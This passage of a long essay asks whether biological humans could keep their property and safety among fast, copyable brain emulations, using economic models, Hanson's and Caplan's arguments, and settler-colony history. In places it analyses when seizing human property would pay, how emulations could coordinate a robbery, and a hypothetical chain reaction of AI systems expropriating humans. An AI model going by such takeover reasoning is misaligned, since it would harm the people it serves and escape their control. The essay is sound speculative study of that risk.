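The emulation writes reports 20 times as fast as the biological human and does repairs twice as fast. In the time each needs for one repair, the emulation could write five reports and the biological human only half a report. Both therefore gain if the emulation gives the human between half a report and five reports for each repair. At two reports per repair, the human does two repairs in an hour and gets four reports, instead of the one they could have written. The emulation writes those four reports in 12 minutes and saves the 30 minutes that the repairs would have taken.

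This example assumes that there is only one emulation, so an hour spent on pipes is an hour lost to reports. If emulations can be copied cheaply, nobody has to give up any reports to get a pipe repaired. They can start another copy. If a copy and its robot body cost $4 an hour, a repair costs $1, and no customer who cares only about the pipe will pay a biological human more than that. The highest wage that the biological human can earn is therefore

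*w* = *c* × *h* ÷ *e*

where *c* is the hourly cost of running another emulation, *h* is what the biological human produces in an hour and *e* is what the emulation produces. Here that comes to $4 × 2 ÷ 4 = $2 an hour, or less if AI systems can do the repairs more cheaply than emulations. The biological human still does better by working than by sitting idle, so comparative advantage holds. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on $2 an hour, especially if emulations also bid up the price of land and energy. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. There were still things that horses could usefully do, but for most of them the work no longer paid for the feed.

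### When taking pays better than trading

A low wage would be bearable if biological humans could live on their savings and property. But property also gives a stronger party something to seize. Suppose that emulations could take everything biological humans own, that doing so would end all trade, and that neither law nor conscience held them back. Trade would then keep the peace only as long as

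*g* > *r*(*L* − *F*)

where *g* is the emulations' yearly gain from trade, *L* the value of what they could seize, *F* the cost of fighting for it and *r* the yearly return on capital. If fighting costs more than the loot is worth, seizure never pays, with or without trade.

| | *g* | *L* | *F* | *r* | Yearly return from seizure | Which pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 600 | 400 | 5% | 10 | Trade |
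| Robots replace most human workers | 5 | 600 | 400 | 5% | 10 | Seizure |
| Power stations become easier to capture intact | 15 | 600 | 200 | 5% | 20 | Seizure |
| The emulations' economy grows very fast | 15 | 600 | 400 | 50% | 100 | Seizure |

In a fast-growing economy, an attacker can put captured chips and power stations to work at once and soon multiply them, while the yearly gain from trading with biological humans is limited by how many of them there are and how fast they work. Salib and Goldstein argued that many rounds of trade can be worth more than one successful attack. That argument depends on each round being worth roughly as much as the last, and on both sides being willing to wait.

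The inequality also applies in reverse. In the slow-and-costly case, biological humans could seize the emulations' property and the emulations themselves. They would have little to gain from a handful of emulations that each cost $40,000 an hour to run, unless one of the emulations knew something very valuable.

### A trade that nobody could steal

The economist Saumitra Jha found a case in which trade between groups kept the peace. His 2013 paper, *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compares Indian towns that were ports in the Middle Ages with other towns. The medieval ports were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, and half as prone from 1950 to 1995, even though their populations were more mixed.

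Jha's explanation is that Muslims had an advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean. The yearly pilgrimage to Mecca brought together merchants from many countries, and non-Muslims couldn't attend. Local Hindus supplied goods and credit that the Muslim traders needed. A Hindu mob could burn a Muslim merchant's warehouse, but it couldn't take over his contacts in Arabia, and no Hindu merchant could easily build the same network. Both sides also needed a way to share the gains, and competition among Muslim traders helped by keeping any one of them from charging too much.

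Jha tried to rule out other explanations for the ports' peace, such as wealth, by using the location of natural harbors, which made some places ports for reasons unrelated to how their residents got along. Most encouragingly, the peace lasted. Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on ocean trade about two centuries before the period Jha studied, but the towns had developed organizations and habits of doing business together that survived the loss. Biological humans could hope that a few generations of trade would leave similar habits among emulations, but for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, two centuries of subjective time pass in about ten weeks.

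### Other customers and future trade

The evidence on trade between countries is more mixed. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Two countries that traded a lot with each other were less likely to fight, because they would lose that trade in a war. But countries that traded a lot with the rest of the world were more likely to fight any one partner, since they could buy and sell elsewhere.

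A city of fast emulations would be in the second position. Its residents would do nearly all their business with one another, and losing their biological customers might hardly affect them. If emulations were slow and costly, they could buy electricity only from biological humans, so they would have much more to lose.

Dependence can also cause wars. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about how much they expect to trade later. Leaders who depend on imports have a strong reason to keep the peace if they expect the supply to continue, but if they expect to be cut off, they have a reason to attack while they still can. Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

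If Copeland is right, threatening to cut off the emulations' electricity would be a poor way to keep them peaceful, at least once they were strong enough to fight. Long supply contracts would be safer. But if everyone knows that robots will be able to maintain the power stations in two years, trade already protects biological humans much less.

The First World War is the standard objection to the idea that trade prevents war. In 1910 the journalist Norman Angell argued that modern economies were so closely linked that even the winner of a war would lose by it. He was largely right about the cost. But although Britain was Germany's largest export market and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner, Germany still went to war with both in 1914.

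Copeland answers that German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials as their rivals grew stronger. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu point out that the crisis began among the less closely linked powers in eastern Europe, and that alliances then drew in the others. Austria-Hungary bought most of Serbia's exports until 1906, when it closed its border to Serbian livestock and Serbia found other customers. By 1914, the two countries had little trade with each other to lose.

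Both explanations are plausible, and neither is very comforting. Even if trade between most emulations and most biological humans were flourishing, one badly connected lineage could start a war with one government, and alliances could draw in the others.

### What could biological humans offer?

In the slow-and-costly case, biological humans have plenty to offer. They supply the electricity, replace failed chips and run the factories that make new ones. Many thousands of people in different countries share the skills this requires, so a few emulations could neither learn them all nor take them by force. The emulations would be in the weaker position, because whoever holds a copy of an emulated chemist, for example, also has everything the chemist knows. But the holder can't simply take an emulation's goodwill. A widow who wants her son back as an emulation wants him to call because he loves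 her, and his employer can't make him love her by threatening him.

Biological humans would have much less to offer fast and cheap emulations, and most of it would fail one of Jha's two tests:

| What biological humans might offer | Could emulations copy it? | Could they seize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs and other physical work | Yes, with good enough robots | No need to |
| Land, power stations and chip factories | Eventually, except for the land | Yes |
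| New people to scan | No, but they may have enough already | Yes, although people scanned by force might not cooperate |
| The affection of living relatives | Only by scanning the relatives too | No |
| Things valued because a biological human made or did them | No | Not if customers want them made freely |

Shares in the emulations' companies are harder to classify, because they have value only as far as courts enforce shareholders' rights. Affection passes both tests, but it would protect few people, since most emulations would probably have relatives in the same few hundred families.

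The last row could matter more than it seems to. People already pay extra for handmade furniture and live music, although machines can supply something very similar. Emulations who remember biological life might pay biological humans to sing or conduct weddings. They would need to spend only a small share of their income on this. If the emulations' economy were 1,000 times the size of today's world economy, a tenth of one percent of it would equal all of today's world output.

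Competition would work against this kind of spending, because a living singer is the sort of luxury Hanson expects successful lineages to give up. The demand would be more likely to last if it came from emulations who had already made their money and retired to slower speeds, where they could also hear the song at its proper pitch.

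## Would shared law and property protect biological humans?

A retired emulation might pay to hear a living singer, but most biological humans can't sing for a living. They would have to live on savings and property, and emulations might be strong enough to take both. Hanson has argued since 1994 that the law could protect biological humans, as long as emulations relied on the same law to protect them from one another.

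### Why short people don't rob tall people

In 1994, Hanson asked what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. He thought they wouldn't, because blond people might be next and nobody could know where the killing would end, and because short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or between slaves and their owners. So he wanted emulations to live and work among biological humans, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or own them.

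Hanson later compared living among powerful robots to moving abroad. If you had to emigrate, you would look for a country where you could prosper without much fear of theft, rather than choosing one by how its people answered a survey about values. If you were retiring, you would care less about whether anyone wanted your skills, but just as much about theft. He argued that biological humans could likewise live comfortably among minds with very strange values if everyone kept the same law. However, he saw a danger in newcomers who could vote to overturn that law.

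In *The Age of Em*, biological humans start out owning everything, lose their jobs to emulations, and retire to live on real estate, shares and patents. In a TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson pointed out that we have many unproductive retirees today and don't kill them for their savings, partly because that would disrupt institutions we share with them. But he also warned that most people own little besides their ability to work. Without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement, they might starve even if everyone obeyed property law.

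### Why majorities seldom rob minorities

The rest of society could rob almost any small group if everyone in it agreed to. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argued that reaching such an agreement is hard, and that doing it once makes it easier to do again, so everyone has more to fear afterward. A group with friends throughout society would also hear about the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest robbing someone else.

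One reader who had doubted Hanson came to accept much of this after asking which of the reasons depend on human nature. Two of the reasons don't depend on it. First, plotters have to recruit a majority before they can protect themselves, and anyone they approach can avoid trouble by reporting them. Second, plotters who succeed end up in a smaller society that has just shown it will rob a minority. The other two reasons may be specific to humans. People feel compassion for the victims, and they tend to conform, which keeps them loyal to the existing law but could also speed its collapse once enough others had abandoned it. All four reasons would apply to emulations at first, so Hanson's argument is stronger for them than for AI systems.

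A simple model shows how much the fear of being next could achieve. Suppose biological humans own a share *s* of all wealth. If emulations seized it and divided it in proportion to what each already had, every emulation's wealth would grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). But the robbery would also raise, by some amount *p*, the chance that an emulation's own group later lost everything. A selfish emulation would gain on average only if

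(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *s*) > 1, which is the same as *p* < *s*

If biological humans owned 30% of everything, robbing them would be worth it to any emulation that put the added risk below 30%, but if they owned a millionth, it would hardly ever be worth it. A commenter in *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a forum discussion of one of Hanson's talks, similarly argued that if biological humans had a tiny enough share, politicians couldn't promise emulations any noticeable gain from taking it. A tiny share of a vast economy could still be plenty to live on. The danger would be greatest at the start, when biological humans still owned most things.

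Speed and copying both make a plot easier. At 1,000 times human speed, emulations could spend a subjective month organizing a robbery in 43 minutes. Biological humans wouldn't hear about it early unless emulated friends or lawyers were watching on their behalf. If a few hundred copy lineages held most of the power, and the copies in each lineage acted together, the plotters would need to persuade perhaps a hundred lineages instead of millions of individuals.

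### Would emulations expect to be next?

Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, applies the same idea to AI systems in *The case for AI property rights*. His example is Alaska, where he puts the value of property at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't seize the property mainly because people everywhere would fear for their own and stop working and investing. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that humans would still have labor to sell.

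His main evidence is Russia. The Bolsheviks seized most land and industry after 1917, and industrial output fell by about 80%. A civil war was also going on, so we can't blame the whole collapse on the seizures. The example also offers limited reassurance, because Lenin didn't foresee the collapse and so wasn't deterred by it. He expected to have the greatest state in the world within half a year. When he changed course a few years later, it was too late for most of the former owners.

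In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026), the interviewer objected that AI systems could choose to rob only those who produce nothing, so anyone still useful would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that today's weaker AI systems will one day be obsolete too and will have savings to lose, so a rule that those who produce nothing lose everything would also threaten them.

This answer fits emulations fairly well. Hanson expects their minds to become less flexible with age, and powerful AI would probably be better than them at most jobs from the start. Emulations might then be the second-weakest group in the economy, and the next to risk losing their property after biological humans. That would give them a strong reason to defend other people's property, but their weakness would also make them less able to defend it.

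Emulations would also retire. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retiree that slowed from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would cut its hardware bill by 99.9%. *The Ghosts Of Em* estimates that slowing further would keep saving much money until around a ten-billionth of human speed, when one subjective second lasts 317 years.

A retired emulation running slowly would, like a biological human, live on savings, produce little and react far too slowly to stop a theft. According to MIT IDE, Hanson expects an emulation to work for about a subjective century before it retires, which takes only five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. Nearly every working emulation would therefore want the law to protect slow people with savings. Hanson's argument depends on this, because he admits that emulations don't expect to become biological humans the way young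 people expect to become old.

But Hanson also compares slow retirees to ghosts. They have little wealth or influence, and he says they aren't very useful as allies. They would protect biological humans mainly by giving workers a stake in how slow minds are treated. Even that would work only if emulations couldn't rob biological humans while sparing their own retirees.

### Half a percent, a hundred times over

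Caplan thinks the arrangement would break down quickly. Suppose each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating biological humans. The chance that *n* generations in a row leave them alone is 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. If 100 generations pass in a calendar year, the chance of expropriation within the year is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%

At 1,000 times human speed, emulations live through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so 100 generations in that time would last ten subjective years each. There would be only 40 generations if each lasted 25 subjective years, roughly the length of a biological human generation, and only ten if each lasted as long as one of Hanson's century-long careers.

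| Chance of expropriation per generation | 10 generations a year | 40 generations a year | 100 generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 87% |

Caplan's 0.5% is only an illustration, and the historical record doesn't provide a clear replacement. One example from the forum discussion is the trust Benjamin Franklin funded in 1790, which paid out 200 years later, as he had planned. Islamic charitable endowments, a less encouraging example from the same discussion, once held a large part of several economies, but one commenter believed that none founded around the year 1000 still exists. Even if one in a hundred had survived, that would imply a loss rate of about 4.5% per decade, nine times Caplan's figure if a generation lasts ten years. But an endowment can fail through fraud or bad management while the property system around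 it survives.

The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others, but much of the risk would depend on lasting conditions, such as how well the first laws were designed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is fragile, with a 5% risk in each generation, and a 90% chance that it is sound, with no risk. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is now only about 10%, because a sound system stays sound. Biological humans who got through the first year would also have good evidence that their system was sound.

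Risks can also be connected in a more dangerous way. Filan imagined many AI systems existing at the same time, each with a 0.5% chance of seizing something from humans. Once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 copy lineages instead of 100 generations, the chance that at least one would start is again 39%, but within a single generation. Assadi conceded that such a chain reaction was somewhat concerning, but replied that the others might punish the first offender to protect the system.

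How soon the risk arrives depends on how fast emulations run. At five times human speed, with Caplan's other assumptions unchanged, 100 generations take 200 calendar years, and the risk in any one year is about 0.25%. At that rate, most biological humans would die of something else first. But some of the risk might depend on calendar time rather than subjective time. If emulations were most likely to turn on biological humans after a hostile law or a failed harvest, running faster wouldn't make those events more frequent.

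Hanson replied that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book. He had offered "a reasonable hope", with few guarantees, that biological humans would survive the year or two of the emulation era, and he could say little about what came after. Caplan answered that in Hanson's own scenario, biological humans would probably be wiped out one year into the era. He said this had nothing to do with guarantees and asked what was wrong with the argument.

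That slightly overstates his own figures, which don't pass 50% until about 17 months, and biological humans could be expropriated without being exterminated. The better answer, which Hanson didn't give, is that the generations wouldn't be independent, though this helps only if the system is sound to begin with. Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks owners would breed emulations for docility.

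### Losing property without a robbery

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thought even Hanson's hope was too optimistic. In *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that such clever emulations would probably find a way to take all of biological humans' income. Biological humans would then go extinct unless the emulations gave them some kind of welfare.

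Baum didn't say how they would do it, but they might not need to commit a crime. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that in a competitive AI economy, humans could start out owning all the capital and still fail to keep the proceeds, even if no upheaval followed. It compares them to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, many landed families kept their estates but lost their dominant position as factories and railways became more important than land.

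Biological humans could lose money legally through fees. Hanson assumes that the emulation economy doubles every month. At 1,000 times human speed, a month is about 83 subjective years, so the economy grows by about 0.8% per subjective year. Suppose an emulated fund manager charges 1% per subjective year, which seems modest to her. Her biological client's savings would shrink even if their returns matched the economy's growth. Competition among managers would push the fee down, and a sensible client would insist on a contract in calendar time. But the client would need to think of that beforehand, and of every similar trick that someone with a thousand subjective years to plan might invent.

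Biological humans could hire emulations to look after their interests, as widows and orphans hire trustees. The humans would then depend on these emulations' honesty and on courts whose judges would probably also be emulations.

### Minorities with property but little power

Some historical cases test whether shared law protects people who are rich but politically weak. In August 1972 the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They made up less than 1% of the population and owned much of its commerce. Tens of thousands left with almost nothing, and Amin gave their businesses to soldiers and supporters, who mismanaged many of them until they failed. Within months he had also seized British-owned companies and tea estates.

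As Hanson's theory predicts, the economy suffered and other owners were next. But neither danger stopped Amin. The soldiers who got the shops gained at once, and the damage came later and fell mostly on other people.

Neighboring Kenya also had a prosperous Asian minority, descended largely from the same migrations. In the late 1960s the government restricted trading by people who weren't citizens, and many Asians left for Britain. But it never drove out the whole community, and those who stayed mostly kept their property. Asians were just as visible in Kenya as in Uganda, so visibility can't explain the difference. Kenya's leaders had growing business interests and wanted foreign investment, so they had more to lose from a general panic about property.

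Democracy and courts don't always protect a minority. In 1942 the United States government removed almost everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, about 110,000 people, most of them American citizens. Many had to sell their farms and shops within days, at very low prices. The Supreme Court upheld the removal. Other Americans don't seem to have stopped investing for fear of being next, probably because the removal was based on ancestry and they could see that they were safe. Congress apologized in 1988, 46 years later, and paid each survivor $20,000. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that delay as 46,000 years.

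But in Hawaii, which Japan had actually attacked, the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of the nearly 160,000 people of Japanese ancestry. They made up more than a third of the population, and the islands' economy couldn't run without them. The comparison is discouraging for biological humans in the fast-and-cheap case, who would be few and whose work nobody would need.

Foreign shareholders are a more hopeful precedent. They own trillions of dollars' worth of American companies and neither vote nor work in the United States, yet the government lets those companies pay them dividends. Confiscation would frighten off future investors and might provoke other governments. Biological humans would have similar protection while emulations needed to borrow from them to buy hardware, but would lose it once emulations had enough savings of their own.

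These cases are too few to settle the matter, and in all of them both sides lived at the same speed. But they suggest that a minority is safest when the people in power expect to need its work or money, and that people have little fear of being next when the law clearly defines who the victims are.

### How easy would the line be to draw?

The line between emulated and biological people would be exceptionally clear, because a person either runs on a computer or doesn't. By contrast, no obvious height separates short people from tall ones, and marriage blurs ancestry within a few generations. Governments would probably record which people are emulated, if only to plan for electricity and medical care.

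A clear line between biological humans and emulations makes robbery easier to organize because it is what game theorists call a focal point, an obvious choice that people can settle on without discussing it. An emulation invited to rob biological humans could guess that others would draw the line in the same place, and so expect more of them to join in. It could also expect the robbery to stop there. In the model, this lowers *p*, the added risk that the robber's own group will be next, which makes robbery more attractive. Working emulations might then feel little need to defend biological humans to protect their own retirement, since a law against biological owners wouldn't apply to slow emulations.

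Assadi doubts that a natural dividing line is enough to cause a conflict, since most of the ways one could divide the world have never led to a war. He thinks AI systems would be most likely to unite against humans if humans enslaved them, and points out that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres, as in Haiti in 1804. If the law treated emulations as property, it would create a legal division between emulated and biological people and give emulations a grievance.

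Mixed ownership would make it harder to single out biological humans' property. An emulated husband and his biological wife might own a house together. A pension fund might invest for both retired emulations and biological teachers, and a scanned woman's fortune might belong jointly to her copies and her children. A government could still seize the biological owners' shares, but it would have to trace them through these arrangements. The seizure would probably also lower the price of the fund's other assets, giving emulated retirees their own reason to object.

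In the slow-and-costly case, emulations would be the minority that needed protection. A biological majority would gain almost nothing by seizing the savings of a hundred emulations, but it would also have little fear that its own savings would be seized next. An emulation could make itself harder to single out by keeping its money in the same banks, funds and family trusts as its biological relatives.

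## What do breakaway settler colonies suggest?

A hundred emulations with savings in a local bank would be a minority in a human country. If their numbers grew, they might want their own government, as many settlers did. English settlers in North America and Spanish settlers in South America kept their home country's language, law and religion, and had relatives there. Some of their descendants still went to war against its army, though descendants of other settlers travelled overseas to support their home country in war.

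In this analogy, emulations are the settlers and biological humanity is the metropole, the home country that founds and governs a colony. Scanning corresponds to the voyage, and the companies and governments that control the hardware correspond to royal governors.

### How British subjects became Americans

In 1748 Sarah Silsbe, a ten-year-old in Boston, stitched into her embroidery that she belonged to the English nation. The historian T. H. Breen argues in *Ideology and Nationalism on the Eve of the American Revolution* (1997) that most colonists felt much as she did until the 1760s. They bought British goods, fought the French alongside British troops, and assumed that being British made them the equals of people in England.

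Distance made settler colonies hard to govern. A letter could take two months to cross the Atlantic, so the situation had often changed by the time London answered a complaint. In 1775, Edmund Burke told Parliament, "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution."

Britain had also run up large debts in its war with France. In 1765 Parliament taxed newspapers and legal papers in the colonies, which elected none of its members. Colonists paid far less tax than people in Britain. Parliament repealed the tax a year later but declared that it could make laws for the colonies on any subject. It had made a similar declaration about Ireland in 1720.

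Breen thinks the size of the taxes can't explain how angry the colonists were. In his view, they were shocked to discover that English people thought them inferior. John Adams protested that colonists were "as handsome as old English folks, and so should be as free". Silas Downer of Rhode Island said in 1768 that obeying an absolute king would be less humiliating than obeying fellow subjects who were only the colonists' equals. An emulation might likewise find it easier to accept a strict law that applied to everyone than a biological neighbor's right to switch it off.

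Some people looked for a compromise. In 1774 Joseph Galloway of Pennsylvania proposed an American parliament that would share power with the British one, and the colonists' congress set the plan aside by a single vote. Adam Smith suggested giving the colonies seats in Parliament in proportion to the taxes they paid. He expected America to be paying more than Britain in little more than a century, and thought the capital would then move there. If emulations were given the same offer, power would shift to them much faster. If they paid 1% of all taxes and their payments doubled every month, they would be paying more than half after seven months.

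The colonists also stopped needing protection. Until 1763 they relied on British soldiers against the French in Canada, but the Seven Years' War removed France as a major power in North America, as Copeland notes in *Fighting for a Continent*. Some people in Britain had suggested leaving Canada to the French to keep the colonists dependent. Benjamin Franklin answered in 1760 that colonies which couldn't unite against the French would hardly unite against Britain unless it oppressed them badly. Sixteen years later he signed the Declaration of Independence. France then joined the war on the colonists' side, and its navy helped trap the British army at Yorktown in 1781.

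A threatening AI system might keep emulations and biological humans united as long as they feared it, and it might later help one group against the other.

### Counting the word "America"

The political scientist Richard Merritt counted place names in colonial newspapers from 1735 to 1775 to see which community the writers had in mind. He found that "America" overtook "British colonies" in 1770, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nationalism*. But the English treated the colonists as a separate people before the colonists did. Breen reports that Merritt also found English writers regularly calling the colonists "American" from 1763, about a decade before the colonists used the name for themselves.

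*From "British Subjects" to "American People"* (Cecconi, 2021) examines 110 newspaper pieces about relations with Britain, from papers on both sides. The most frequent word for the place or its people was "colonies" from 1764 to 1770, "America" from 1771 to 1776 and "States" from 1777 to 1783. These counts are a rough guide to colonists' feelings, since printers weren't typical colonists and writers couldn't refer to the United States before it existed.

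Historians still disagree about whether an American identity formed before or after the Revolution, as Trautsch explains. *American Foreign Relations* argues that Philadelphia seemed as remote as London to someone in Georgia, and that national feeling became widespread only with the War of 1812. If that is right, many colonists fought Britain before they had another nation to be loyal to. Emulations might also need only a shared grievance to act together, and could come to see themselves as one people later.

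Merritt's dates also suggest that constant talk of "the emulations" could help create the group that biological humans feared, even if most emulations still identified with their nationality or profession.

### Barred from the top in Spanish America

Spain's American colonies broke away a generation later. Their leaders were mostly creoles, people of Spanish descent born in the Americas. In *Creole Pioneers*, the political scientist Benedict Anderson asks why creoles came to see Spaniards as foreigners when the two groups shared a language, religion and ancestry.

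His answer begins with careers. Spaniards born in Spain made up less than 5% of the 3.2 million whites in Spanish America in 1800, yet only four of the 170 viceroys who governed there for the king before 1813 were creoles. A Spaniard might serve in Cartagena, Lima and finally Madrid, but a creole from Mexico, even one born a week after his father arrived, usually served only in Mexico and could rise no further than its capital.

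As they rose through the ranks, creole officials kept meeting one another and came to see the territory they traveled around as their own. Local newspapers had a similar effect on readers by putting news of one colony's ships, prices and weddings on the same page. Anderson thinks this helps explain why the empire broke into 18 countries instead of one. *Identity, Enlightenment and Political Dissent* finds his account useful because resentment of Spaniards alone wouldn't have attached anyone to Chile or Venezuela in particular.

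*Racial, Religious, and Civic Creole Identity in Colonial Spanish America* reports that Creoles gained a good deal of local control and often won over Spanish newcomers through bribes or marriage, but still felt voiceless. Emulations might feel the same if they ran hospitals and power stations but could never sit on the board that decided when to pause them. If the same few jobs were open to every emulation, they would also keep meeting one another in those jobs.

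Spain made the grievance worse by demanding more money. Its yearly revenue from Mexico rose from about 3 million pesos in the early eighteenth century to 14 million by the end of the century, and only 4 million of that was spent on running Mexico.

*Creole Nationalism*, though, describes a resentful rivalry over jobs that had lasted three centuries, and the empire held together for nearly all of that time. Then in 1808 Napoleon invaded Spain, made its king abdicate and put his own brother on the throne. Colonists had to decide whom to obey. From 1810, local committees took power in Caracas, Buenos Aires and elsewhere, at first mostly in the captive king's name. When the king returned in 1814, he sent troops to restore the old order, and by the mid-1820s Spain had lost all its colonies on the American mainland.

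Emulations might similarly tolerate an unfair arrangement for a long time, then abandon it when the government behind it collapsed. They would have particular reason to worry if nobody could tell them who now had the power to shut them down.

Portugal's royal family escaped Napoleon by moving to Brazil, where it stayed for 13 years. Brazil later became independent under the king's son and, unlike Spanish America, remained one country. Anderson mentions other reasons for this, including that well-off Brazilians had gone to university in Portugal and that Brazilian creoles had better access to high posts.

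But people in Portugal disliked being governed from Rio de Janeiro. A revolution that began there in 1820 brought the king home, and when the new parliament tried to put Brazil back under Lisbon's control, Brazil declared independence in 1822. This may be the best historical parallel for a world in which emulations become richer and more powerful than biological humans. The biological humans might rebel first, because they would be used to being in charge.

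### The colonies that stayed

Canada, Australia and New Zealand also became independent, but without a war against Britain. After armed rebellions in Canada in 1837 and 1838, the British government's investigator, Lord Durham, recommended letting the colonists run their own domestic affairs. From 1848, Canadian ministers answered to an elected assembly instead of the governor. Most of the Australian colonies and New Zealand got similar governments in the 1850s. Britain kept control of foreign policy for much longer. In 1931 it agreed to make laws for the three countries only with their consent.

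More than 130,000 soldiers from the three countries died in the First World War, most of them thousands of miles from home. In 1939 Canada was free to stay out, but its parliament chose to declare war a week after Britain did.

Australians' loyalty to Britain had limits. They voted twice against conscription during the First World War. In December 1941, with Japan advancing and Britain unable to send much help, Prime Minister John Curtin announced that Australia now looked to America, "free of any pangs" about its ties with Britain. Until then, Australians had stayed loyal both out of affection for Britain and because they needed its navy, so it is hard to tell how loyal they would have been with only one of those reasons.

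### Breaking away to keep others down

White settlers in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had governed themselves since 1923. By 1965 they numbered about 220,000 and lived among some 4 million Africans, hardly any of whom could vote. Britain refused to grant full independence without progress toward majority rule. Prime Minister Ian Smith, who had flown for Britain in the Second World War, declared independence anyway. His declaration imitated the American one but ended with "God Save The Queen".

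The British government had already ruled out using force. Sending troops would have been difficult, and many British people thought of white Rhodesians as "kith and kin". Britain and later the United Nations imposed sanctions instead. The settlers held out for 14 years, until sanctions and a guerrilla war brought them to an agreement, and Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule in 1980.

Self-government did not keep these settlers loyal. They wanted to keep ruling other people, and Britain stood in the way. Anderson describes the same motive in earlier revolts. When Spain issued a more humane slave law in 1789, Venezuelan planters resisted until Spain suspended it. Thomas Jefferson was among the Virginia planters enraged when the royal governor offered freedom to slaves who left rebel masters.

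A powerful copy lineage that lived off the forced labor of other emulations might break away for this reason if a biological government tried to free those workers. Biological humans would then be on the side of most emulations, but their family feeling for the lineage's founder might make them slow to act, as similar feeling did in Britain.

### What separated the peaceful cases from the violent ones?

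| Colony | Say in government before the break | Need for the home country's protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen Colonies | Elected assemblies, but Parliament claimed the last word | Much less after 1763 | War of independence |
| Spanish America | Some local influence, but hardly any of the top posts | Spain couldn't protect itself in 1808 | Wars of independence |
| Canada | Control of domestic affairs from 1848 | High, mainly against the United States | Gradual independence and alliance |
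| Australia and New Zealand | Control of domestic affairs from the 1850s | High, mainly at sea | Gradual independence and alliance |
| Rhodesia | Almost complete self-rule for whites | Britain had become an obstacle to white rule | Illegal break, sanctions and guerrilla war |

Britain gave the later dominions real power while they still wanted its protection, so they could ask for more without fighting. Scotland fits this pattern too. Breen describes how Scots gained from trade after the 1707 union with England and became some of the empire's keenest patriots. Ireland's ruling Protestants complained of unequal treatment in much the same terms as the Americans, but they couldn't risk breaking away because they needed English help to control the Catholic majority.

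The dominions were also small. In 1914 Canada, Australia and New Zealand had about 14 million people between them, compared with Britain's 46 million, so Britain risked little by being generous. It would be harder to make the same concessions to a population that doubled every month.

Emulations might run too fast for gradual reform to work. Canada waited 83 years between its first responsible government and the Statute of Westminster in 1931. Emulations running at five times human speed would experience 83 years in about 17 calendar years, enough time for several elections and new laws. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 83 years in about a month, and a one-year parliamentary debate about their rights would last 1,000 years for them.

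### Settlers against settlers

Many colonists opposed independence. Cecconi estimates that about a third of the population were loyalists, though other historians' estimates are closer to a fifth. Adverts 250 Project (2026) points out that the war was as much a civil war among colonists as a war with Britain. In May 1776, a New York newspaper ran a notice headed "STOP A TORY!" ("Tory" was the patriots' name for a loyalist).

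Some loyalists held royal offices or had arrived recently from Britain. Others belonged to religious or ethnic minorities that trusted a distant king more than the local majority. Thousands of enslaved people also escaped to the British side because it offered them freedom. Small copy lineages might likewise want biological humans to keep some power if they feared a few giant lineages more than they feared the biological majority.

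The American Revolution divided families. Benjamin Franklin's son William, the royal governor of New Jersey, stayed loyal to Britain, and the two never fully reconciled. Among emulations, even two copies of the same person might take opposite sides after living among different people for a century.

About 60,000 loyalists left the United States after the Revolutionary War. Many went to what is now Canada, which is one reason Canada remained British. An emulation on the losing side could leave in seconds, but only if someone elsewhere was willing to run it.

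### After independence

Trade with Britain recovered quickly because Americans still wanted British goods and British merchants still offered them credit. Britain barred American ships from its Caribbean islands, but by the late 1790s it was selling more to the United States than it had ever sold to the colonies.

The two countries went to war again in 1812, partly over who counted as British. British law didn't allow anyone born a subject to give up that status, so naval officers took sailors off American ships and forced them to serve, including some who had become American citizens. A government might take the same view of someone it had allowed to be scanned, and claim authority over every copy wherever it ran. Americans had other motives for the war, and some hoped to conquer Canada. American troops invaded Canada and burned public buildings in what is now Toronto, and British troops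 later burned the White House. The peace treaty left the border unchanged.

Britain and the United States never fought each other again, despite serious crises in 1861 and 1895, and in 1917 they became allies. By then the former colony had overtaken Britain, in population around 1860 and in economic output soon afterward, and Britain mostly chose to accommodate the change. This precedent is encouraging for biological humans, but the shift took most of a century, which gave Britain time to adjust and to become more worried about Germany.

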